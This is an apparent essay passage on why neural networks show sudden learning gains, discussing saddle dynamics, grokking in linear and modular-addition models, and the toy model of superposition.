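The flat stretches in the loss curve occur near saddle points. When every weight is zero, the gradient is zero too, because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. The gradient is also close to zero once the network has learned only the first mode, because the learned weights have no error left to correct and the weights for the other modes are still tiny. The loss would still fall if any unlearned mode grew, so this point is a saddle rather than a minimum. The strongest remaining mode grows fastest and moves the network to the next saddle.

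In this setting every critical point except the best solution is a saddle, so a network can be slow but never trapped. Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks could get trapped because a penalty on large weights created extra valleys. Here no valleys appear or disappear, and the network needs no random push.

It is difficult to prove in full that training visits the saddles in sequence. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that a deep linear network with very small initial weights passes near a series of saddles, each adding one or more modes, and proves this for the passage from the first saddle to the second. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the whole sequence of saddles and jump times for a simpler network in which each input has its own pair of weights.

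The staircase depends on small initial weights. Jacot and colleagues also showed that a wide network with large enough initial weights begins close to a best solution and far from any saddle. It then learns smoothly, even with the same data and layers.

### A late jump that depends on the scoring

In Saxe and colleagues' networks, the loss itself drops suddenly. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports delayed generalisation in a model whose loss always decreases smoothly. The model has a single layer of weights, so its loss has no saddle or plateau. A "teacher" with fixed random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" with the same design learns from a limited set of these examples.

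Let D be the difference between the student's and the teacher's weights. By chance, a limited set of training inputs varies more in some directions than in others. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance ν, gradient descent shrinks the component of D in proportion to e^(−2ηνt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. If ν is small, that component shrinks slowly and adds little to the training loss, because the training inputs vary little in that direction. Fresh inputs vary equally in all directions, so the same component counts fully in the test loss, which therefore falls more slowly than the training loss.

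The size of this lag depends mainly on λ, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For large samples, the smallest variance is (1 − √λ)². With nine dimensions for every ten examples, λ is 0.9 and the smallest variance is about 0.0026, compared with an average of 1. In this case, the test loss approaches 380 times the training loss late in training.

None of this is abrupt. The jump comes in when Levi and colleagues score the student, counting an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. Accuracy then depends on the loss L alone:

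accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L))

Here erf is the error function, which climbs from 0 to 1. The same rule applies to training and test data, and each accuracy reaches 95 per cent when its own loss falls to about ε/4. Because the test loss gets there later, the student appears to memorise first and understand afterwards. For a very strict threshold the delay is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

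which grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

Levi and colleagues' experiments used 1,000 input dimensions, a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001. For λ = 0.9, their equations for the loss predict that training accuracy reaches 95 per cent at about step 2,400 and test accuracy at about step 23,000. For λ = 0.1, with ten examples per dimension, both reach 95 per cent near step 300, only about 20 steps apart. Nothing special happens inside the student when its loss crosses the threshold, and Levi and colleagues call the late rise in test accuracy "an artifact of the definition of accuracy".

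This accounts for the delay better than for the steepness. In the example with λ = 0.9, test accuracy is already about 17 per cent when training accuracy reaches 95 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent near step 10,600. This looks like a late, steep rise on the logarithmic time axis common in work on grokking, but a long climb on a linear axis. Power and colleagues' division run is somewhat similar, since the climb took up most of the run.

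Scoring several outputs together makes accuracy rise much more steeply. With one output, the loss has to fall about a thousandfold to bring accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent. With 50 outputs and a threshold on their average squared error, the loss only has to halve, because chance variation between examples largely cancels out.

The delay does not require weight decay. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the training inputs do not vary in some directions. More training never corrects the student's errors in those directions, so the test loss levels off above zero. Levi and colleagues found that the same formulas, slightly adjusted, also fit a two-layer linear network and one with 200 tanh neurons.

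### The same curve outside neural networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced late generalisation in models that are not neural networks. One was ordinary linear regression on two training points. The sign of the correct answer depended on a single number x, but the model also received x², x³ and sin(100x) as distractions. They started the weight on x at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9. The model soon fitted its two training points using the distractions. Its accuracy on new points caught up only after about 2,000 passes through the data, as a penalty on large weights shrank the weights on the distractions. Without the penalty, the late improvement did not occur.

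Miller and colleagues saw similar delays in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a new point from its similarity to known ones. In one test, the method had to fit a sine wave by adjusting only two settings, so they could plot how error and complexity varied with both. Of the three starting points they tried, only the one in a region of low error and high complexity led to grokking.

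Miller and colleagues propose a general explanation based on these cases. When complex solutions that fit the training data are easy to reach and simple ones are hard to reach, a model finds a complex one first. The penalty on complexity then moves it slowly towards a simple one, which generalises better. This account is looser than Liu and colleagues' because it does not require good solutions to lie at one particular weight size. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their regression example needed a very specific set-up, and that their measure of complexity shifted during training in some of the Gaussian-process experiments. They do not claim that every case of grokking happens this way.

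Levi and colleagues' student needs no penalty and generalises late because its examples cover some directions poorly. We therefore cannot infer the cause of a late rise in accuracy from the curve alone, even among linear models. The curve is even weaker evidence that a network has found an algorithm, since a model with four weights can produce the same one. The shared curves also do not amount to a minimal-model explanation of the kind Ross defends for neurons, because the systems differ in a way that matters. The delay depends on a penalty in one system and occurs without it in the other.

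### Learning mechanics

Some theorists hope to extend results like these into a general science of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this science learning mechanics in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by analogy with the branches of physics that study how forces move objects. In this analogy, the parameters are the objects and the gradients are the forces. Solvable cases such as deep linear networks play the role of the hydrogen atom, a simple system that physicists can solve completely and then use as a guide to harder ones.

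Simon and colleagues point to four other signs that such a theory is emerging. Networks become simpler to describe in certain limits, such as infinite width. Some overall quantities, including a model's loss as its size increases, follow simple empirical laws. Theorists have begun to work out how settings such as the learning rate should change with a network's size. Networks of different designs, trained on different data, often learn to represent their inputs in similar ways.

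They say the theory should start from the actual equations of training, make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check, and state where it stops applying. They write that "no mechanics is a qualitative science", and they hold their own theory to that standard. A theorist who says that a network was stuck near a saddle must therefore also say how long it will stay there and what would shorten the stay. Saxe and colleagues' formula meets this standard for linear networks, because every quantity in it can be measured before the jump.

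Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics is "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". People train networks to tell cats from dogs because nobody can write down a formula that does it from pixels, and a theory built from compact formulas will have trouble describing what such a network has learned. They leave that work to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and circuits inside trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology.

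They expect each field to help the other. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity, that a circuit sits in a particular subset of components, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold and explain why a circuit forms, much as evolution explains why an organ exists. Interpretability researchers can give theorists specific findings to explain, such as the sines and cosines that networks use for modular arithmetic. On this view, even a completely successful theory of training dynamics would not replace a description of the mechanism.

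### How much the dynamics explain

For linear networks, the dynamics explain why a sudden gain is abrupt, when it occurs, and what the network learns. The gain is abrupt because the two layers amplify each other's growth. Its timing depends on the mode's strength s and starting size u₀, since the mode takes a time of about (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀) to grow. The network learns the mode, which is a known combination of inputs tied to a known combination of outputs.

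The third answer is easy only because the training data determine it. Before training starts, anyone with the data can compute the correlations, split them into modes and write down the finished network's input-output function. A network with fewer hidden neurons than modes learns only the strongest modes, one for each hidden neuron. Examining the trained network would reveal nothing more about how it gets its answers, because a linear function has no intermediate steps to discover.

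The hidden neurons have no fixed roles. Any invertible linear transformation can mix the hidden neurons of a trained linear network without changing its outputs, as long as the next layer applies the inverse. An investigator who found that one neuron handled one mode would therefore learn about that network's random initialization, not about how linear networks do the task. Because this is provable, the explanation can omit individual neurons without being incomplete.

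The account does well on three of the four tests from the debate about neurons. An experimenter can calculate in advance how the jump will move if they strengthen a correlation in the data, shrink the initial weights or add a layer. The formula holds for new data sets and for starting points less orderly than the one it assumes. The derivation also shows why the details of the hidden layer do not matter. The result on the fourth test, mapping, is less clear. A mode's strength corresponds to something real in the weights, but it is spread over the whole hidden layer and is not a part with its own function. A strict mechanist would have to say that the account fails to explain the jump, although no parts remain for a better account to describe. This seems to me a reason to drop mapping as a universal requirement, at least when explaining an event rather than a capacity.

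### Beyond linear networks

One objection is that linear networks leave out what makes real ones hard to understand. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that depth transforms how these networks learn, but they can still represent only linear maps. No linear network can do modular addition, or even compute whether two coins have landed the same way up. Saxe and colleagues expected their solutions to describe some nonlinear networks early in training, while the weights are small and the neurons respond almost linearly, but to fail later. Simon and colleagues list finding a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning as an open problem.

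Work from 2025 and 2026 extends parts of the theory beyond linear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that if a small network has reached a critical point, a larger network of the same design has critical points that compute the same function, for instance with the additional units set to zero. These are often saddles of the larger network. They also show that a large network whose units duplicate one another, or stay at zero, keeps behaving like a smaller one as it trains. It can therefore move from a saddle where it uses one unit to a saddle where it uses two, and so on. A unit may be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, which a language model uses to draw information from other words.

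The cause of the staircase differs between designs. In two-layer linear networks, one mode grows faster than the others because some correlations in the data are stronger. In two-layer networks whose units respond to products of their weights, the random start gives one unit an advantage, and it grows faster than the rest. Changing the correlations should therefore alter the plateaus in the first kind of network, and changing the random start should alter them in the second. The landscape results cover deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues worked out the dynamics in detail only for two layers, partly by heuristic argument.

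Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deep networks leave their first saddle when their neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Along the best escape route, the leading pattern in the weights of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, or at least twice as strong in layer 16. A single pattern therefore stands out in the deeper layers at first, much as it does in a linear network.

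*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth neurons and one output. The duration depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. If one layer starts at a small scale ε, the duration does not grow as ε shrinks. With two such layers it grows as ln(1/ε), and with r ≥ 3 such layers it grows as 1/ε^(r−2). Linear networks follow the same scaling, and the paper's experiments closely matched the theory.

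The result also shows that the first escape may involve little of a nonlinear task. Rawal and DeWeese find that even when the target combines several nonlinear features, the network leaves the saddle once, with all the features growing together in fixed proportions along a single direction. At that stage it is learning the part of the task that a linear network could learn. The theory also requires some straightforward correlation between the inputs and the correct output. The coin problem has none, since knowing one coin doesn't help predict whether the two match, so the formula gives no waiting time for it.

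According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has established that deeper networks continue from saddle to saddle throughout training after the first escape. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) follows the whole of training, but only in networks with two layers. It divides the neurons into active ones, which already affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero. A dormant neuron turns towards a useful direction much faster than it grows. The first to reach full size becomes active, the loss drops, and the remaining error determines which direction is useful to the neurons that are still dormant. Repeating this cycle predicts the order, timing and size of the drops. The predictions matched experiments on several network designs, but the proof that the method converges to true gradient descent covers only the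 simple networks with a separate pair of weights for each input.

Kunin and colleagues also applied the method to a two-layer network learning modular addition, where it predicts that the network learns its frequencies one at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. They knew which features to look for in the steps of the loss because interpretability researchers had already found that networks use frequencies to do modular arithmetic.

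## Modular addition: delayed generalisation with a known circuit

No linear network can do modular addition, just as none can solve the coin problem, and knowing only one of the two numbers does not help predict the answer. Interpretability researchers have worked out how trained networks add. Theorists have proposed several explanations of the late jump in accuracy that make little or no use of those findings.

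### The task and the delay

The network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by p, which is usually a prime. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that researchers discovered delayed generalisation by accident, when one of them forgot to stop a training run before leaving for a vacation. Power and colleagues then found it on many operations, but not all. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of all input pairs. With larger training sets, performance on training and unseen examples tended to improve together.

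Their division run is closely related to addition because, modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so dividing two numbers amounts to subtracting their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 2, 4, 3. To divide 3 by 4, subtract the exponent of 4, which is 2, from the exponent of 3, which is 3. The result is 1, so the answer is 2, which is correct because 4 × 2 leaves a remainder of 3. For a network given only arbitrary symbols, division modulo 97 is therefore the same task as subtraction modulo 96, apart from the entries that contain zero. The loss on unseen examples still changed during this run's long flat stretch, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

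Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers modulo 113. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each step used all the training data. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 steps.

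### How the network adds

The network first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores that angle as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). At frequency 14, for instance, adding 1 to a number moves its point 14/113 of the way round. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

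The attention heads and neurons then combine the two numbers by multiplying their sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the sum on the same circle. A full turn changes nothing, so the circle takes care of the remainder automatically. The last layer gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

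The score is 1 when c is the correct answer and lower otherwise. The network adds up the scores from its five circles and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Adding 3 and 4 modulo 5 illustrates the procedure. At frequency 1, each unit corresponds to 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which correspond to 144°, the position of 2. The table gives the scores at this frequency and at frequency 2, where each unit corresponds to 144°.

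| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but adding a second increases its lead over the next-best answer from 0.69 to 2.5. The effect is much greater modulo 113, where neighbouring points on a circle are only about 3° apart. With a single frequency, the lead would be about 0.0015. With the network's five frequencies, weighted equally, it is about 2.4, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on some circles is far from it on others.

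Nanda and colleagues tested this description by substituting it for parts of the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their output with the formula raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not change accuracy. The last layer uses ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Networks with other depths, primes and shares of the data gave broadly similar results. The description therefore passes the tests of mapping, intervention and new cases about as well as any account of a neural network.

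### Two progress measures and three stages

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how far the circuit had developed at each point in training. They used two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change gradually before the visible jump. For the restricted loss, they removed everything from the network's output except the terms that the circuit produces at the five frequencies. This loss falls as the circuit improves, even if other parts of the network interfere with its answers. For the excluded loss, they removed only the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies and mostly survive this removal, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

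| Stage | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed and more sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both stages. Further runs supported this, as networks with less weight decay took much longer to generalise, and those without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not generalise.

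These measures show that a flat accuracy curve can hide some 8,000 steps of steady progress. But they could not have served as a warning, because computing either one requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Researchers disagree about how many algorithms networks learn for this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the circuit described above the Clock and reports another, the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles. The Clock multiplies sines and cosines, which it can do because attention can multiply. The Pizza instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points and doubles its angle. In the example above, 3 and 4 sit at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint is at 252°. Doubling that gives 504°, which is 144° again.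 This requires only an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

The Pizza fails when two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. Its scores are therefore the Clock's scores multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the numbers approach opposite positions. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart in networks trained on addition modulo 59. In a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A transformer with ordinary attention behaved like the Clock. When they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned algorithm switched sharply from one to the other. Some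 networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in circles at all.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus cannot be split up in this way, but a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds only to answers near one another on its circle. Combining several frequencies leaves one answer scoring well above the rest. They proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a wide margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found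 this slow growth in Clocks, in Pizzas and in plain networks without attention.

The two papers mostly disagree about which differences matter. Predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong requires knowing whether it uses a Clock or a Pizza, but predicting roughly how many frequencies it will use does not. Researchers know the circuit only for the kinds of network they have analysed.

### Two circuits and their costs

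*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the jump to competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. This explanation requires both circuits to exist, and it depends on how fast each develops and how large a parameter norm each needs to produce logits of a given size, but not on how either circuit works.

Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers. This usually requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small parameters. When a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both fit the training data, training can reduce the combined loss and weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. If the generalising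 circuit is more efficient but slower to develop, the network memorises first and generalises later.

To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables and let gradient descent adjust only the strength of each. The generalising table was right on every pair, while the memorising table was right on the training pairs and confidently wrong on the rest. They made each strength the product of two numbers and gave the generalising table a smaller initial strength, an arrangement that also delays learning in linear networks. The simulation produced a late fall in the loss on unseen pairs, so the late jump does not require trigonometry or any other particular method of adding. When they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, that loss never fell, and when both tables learned equally fast, there was no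 delay.

The theory also implies a critical amount of training data, above which a rule is more efficient than memorisation. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the data grow, whereas a rule covers new examples without needing larger parameters. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that more than 95 per cent of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. For a given score, the size of the parameters rose with the amount of data in the first group and stayed constant in the second. These measurements weaken Ayonrinde and Jaburi's objection that efficiency is merely hypothesised, although Varma and colleagues needed Nanda's circuit to make them.

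Below the critical amount of data, memorising requires smaller weights than generalising, so Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalised would stop generalising if training continued on a small enough part of its data. They named this ungrokking. To test it, they trained networks on the full table until every answer was correct, then continued with a subset. Accuracy on the omitted pairs stayed high for large subsets and fell almost to zero for small ones, with a sharp boundary between them. As they had also predicted, changing the strength of weight decay did not move the boundary, because weight decay penalises both circuits in the same way.

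Near the critical amount of training data, the two circuits should be almost equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking, which their theory allowed but did not strictly imply. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with clearly improved but imperfect accuracy on unseen pairs. One settled at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more training.

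Ungrokking is the more impressive result, because nobody had reported it before and the theory predicted where it should and should not happen. The theory identifies the circuit that should eventually dominate, but it does not predict when the jump will happen, or explain why the generalising circuit develops slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. It also relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their division run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect on the parameters, and they regard their explanation as incomplete rather than wrong.

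### Accounts that leave out the circuit

A theory published before anyone had described the circuit comes closer to predicting when the network will generalise. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) studies a toy network that assigns each number a point, adds the points for the two inputs, and passes the total to a decoder that outputs the answer. Suppose the network has learned from its training data that 6 + 8 = 14. If the points for 5 and 9 add up to the same total as the points for 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input and must also output 14 for 5 + 9, even though that sum was not in the training data. The network generalises to the extent that its points form such matching sums.

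Liu, Kitouni and colleagues replaced the true loss with a much simpler one that ignores the decoder. Writing E for a number's point, it is the average of

|E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²

over training pairs with i + j = m + n, divided by the total squared length of all the points. Training on this effective loss moves the points towards an evenly spaced straight line, provided the data contain enough matching sums to leave no other arrangement. For the numbers 0 to 9, this requires about 40 per cent of the possible sums. Above that threshold, the slowest distortion of the line shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ can be calculated from the list of training pairs, so the time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ. More data generally means a larger λ and a shorter wait. Trained toy networks showed the same threshold and the same trend, though not the exact times.

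This account lets us derive a waiting time from the data, which we cannot do from the circuit. But the toy network mostly did ordinary addition, and its designers built the addition into it, so the theory cannot explain how a network learns to add. The theory's success also depends partly on the decoder, which it leaves out. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues point out that a decoder may give the same answer for a whole slice of the plane, so totals that are far apart in the theory count as equal in the network.

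Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. A network whose parameters w have barely moved from their starting values w₀ is well approximated by

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here x is the input and ∇f contains the output's sensitivity to each parameter. Theorists call this the lazy regime because training only reweights features already in the random network. In the rich regime, the parameters move far enough to change the features themselves. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data with poorly suited initial features and learns better ones later. Grokking then requires enough data for the better features to generalise, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

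Kumar and colleagues tested the proposal by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With a large α, a tiny change in the parameters is enough to fit the training data, so the features change late. With a small α, the parameters have to change more, and the features change early. Lowering α gradually removed the delay in the transformer from Nanda's experiments and in a network that classifies handwritten digits. *Omnigrok*, by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, had produced a delay by starting the network with oversized weights. In the digits experiment, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay without changing those weights, and they argue that large weights matter because they make a network lazy.

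They also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay. It generalised late while the overall size of its weights was increasing. This rules out shrinking weights as a general explanation of grokking, though they may still cause the delay in other networks. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses the same two phases, a quick approach to the lazy solution and a slow drift to the rich one. It treats weight decay as something that can trigger or speed up the second phase.

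Adjusting α changes the delay in very different tasks, which is good evidence that the theory is right about one cause of the delay. However, Kumar and colleagues do not predict how long training must last before the features change. Their theory also does not describe what the network has learned, because "features" can mean anything from the strokes of a digit to the cosines of a number.

The analysis in Wang (2026), *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, is even further removed from the circuit. Wang takes the gradient for every parameter at a given moment and places these values on an artificial graph unrelated to the network's own connections. Any value above a high threshold passes part of itself to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold too and start a cascade. The largest cascade grows roughly as N^D, where N is the number of parameters and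 D is what Wang calls the effective dimension. Wang found that D rose from 0.90 before the jump to 1.20 after it, while random gradients gave about 0.99.

However, the main experiments do not involve delayed generalisation, because Wang trained and tested the networks on the same four examples. The task was to tell whether two binary inputs differ, which is a version of the coin problem. Wang reports that a companion study found the same rise during grokking on addition modulo 59. D is still better described as an order parameter than as an explanation, because Wang does not derive the moment of crossing from anything known beforehand, and the artificial graph cannot be used to identify the parts responsible.

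### From random weights to cosines

None of these theories explains why training produces sines and cosines. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports that the frequencies in a finished network also appear in how its weights change during training, which is evidence that the frequencies are set during training.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derive the choice from the equations of training. They studied a two-layer network with 512 neurons that learns addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron's incoming weights trace a cosine wave of a single frequency, shifted by some phase φ, and its outgoing weights trace a wave of the same frequency shifted by 2φ. On its own, a neuron gives a noisy vote for the right answer. Across many neurons with evenly spread phases and all 11 possible frequencies, most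 of the noise cancels. For neurons that square their input, the total score of a candidate c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where each square bracket equals 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer, 2, stands out, with false peaks half as tall at 1 and 3.

Random starting weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies, each with its own strength and phase. He and colleagues prove that, if these weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron at first develop independently. Let D be the mismatch between a frequency's outgoing phase and twice its incoming phase. The frequency's strength grows at a rate proportional to cos D, while its phases turn at a rate proportional to sin D until the mismatch disappears. Growth also accelerates as a frequency gets stronger, much as it does for the modes of a linear network.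 A frequency that starts out strong and well aligned therefore comes to dominate the neuron. In principle, someone could predict which frequency will dominate from the random weights before training begins.

This theory covers the features and how fast they emerge, but its proofs do not cover grokking. They assume small starting weights, mainly treat neurons that square their input, and describe training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs. To explain the delay, He and colleagues rely on an experiment with three-quarters of the table and strong weight decay. At first all the frequencies grew, and the network memorised its data with a muddled version of the cosine solution. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies in each neuron while the leading one kept growing, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and accuracy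 slowly approached 100 per cent. The overall size of the weights was still increasing during the sharp drop, whereas in Nanda's transformer it was falling, so late improvement on this task can occur with either trend. He and colleagues give no formula for when it happens.

Their derivation also begins by rewriting the weights as a sum of frequencies, which makes sense because earlier researchers had found frequencies in trained networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticises an earlier analysis for presupposing this link between frequencies and modular addition, and instead tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data. It appeared in October, more than three years after Nanda and colleagues described the circuit.

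## The toy model of superposition: transitions read from the geometry of the loss

Researchers can connect a mechanism to sudden gains more easily in the toy model of superposition than in modular addition. The model has so few parameters that they can calculate its loss at any setting from a formula and see how the network does its task by drawing the parameters. It is also the clearest example for singular learning theory, which describes learning through the geometry of the loss, and for a research programme whose members hope to find mechanisms by following that geometry.

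### Six features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the network to study superposition, their term for a model representing more features than it has dimensions. The network compresses a list of numbers, one for each feature, into a shorter list, then tries to reproduce the original. In one experiment it had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also saw the loss fall in sudden jumps during training.

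Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied an extreme case with six equally important features, only one of which is active at a time. Its value x is a random number between 0 and 1. The network assigns each feature an arrow W in the plane and a bias b, which makes 18 parameters in all. When feature i is active, the output for feature j is

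max(0, x W_i·W_j + b_j)

The dot product W_i·W_j is positive when the two arrows are less than 90° apart, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are more than 90° apart. Ideally, output i equals x and every other output is zero, so the arrows should be well separated.

Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, reproduce four features perfectly, but the other two have no arrow. In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are only 72° apart and about 1.17 long, so a feature at full strength adds 0.42 to each neighbour's output. A bias of −0.28 removes most of this interference. It also lowers the correct output, but the arrows' extra length roughly compensates. The hexagon represents all six features, but it has more interference and needs a bias of −0.62.

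Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the average loss, which adds up an error for each output and divides the total by 18. Interference from a neighbour with dot product p, for example, contributes (p + b)³/p whenever p + b is positive. The pentagon is missing one feature, which contributes 1, and its other five contribute about 0.047 each, so its loss is (1 + 5 × 0.047)/18, or about 0.069. The hexagon's six features contribute about 0.145 each, three times as much, but none is missing, so its loss is 6 × 0.145/18, or about 0.048.

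### Training steps from one polygon to another

Chen and colleagues used this formula to prove that regular polygons are critical points of the loss. For six features, they listed 18 families of critical points, including variants in which some outputs never respond. They do not claim the list is complete.

They then started 30 training runs close to a square, each with 1,000 examples. About a quarter of the runs moved from one catalogued point to another. In a typical run, the network first reproduced three features, using a square with one corner switched off by a large negative bias. It then reproduced four, and finally five. The loss plateaued at the values the formula gives for these arrangements, about 0.153, 0.104 and 0.069, and dropped suddenly between them. The network's estimated complexity rose at every drop, a pattern Chen and colleagues call opposing staircases. Another 400 runs,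 from more varied starting points, also spent most of their time on plateaus at catalogued points.

Each drop is a small sudden gain, because the network becomes able to reproduce one more feature. The staircase resembles the one in linear networks, where each step adds a mode. Saxe and colleagues could calculate when each step would come, but Chen and colleagues have no such formula for how long a run stays on a plateau. They also started the first set of runs near squares to make transitions easier to see, so those runs do not show how often transitions follow an ordinary random start.

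### What the local learning coefficient measures

The complexity measure comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters always changes the function it computes, but this is not true of neural networks. For example, if a neuron passes positive inputs through unchanged, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. In the toy model, rotating the whole polygon has no effect, because the outputs depend only on the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them. A parameter setting that allows such changes is called degenerate, and some settings are more degenerate than others.

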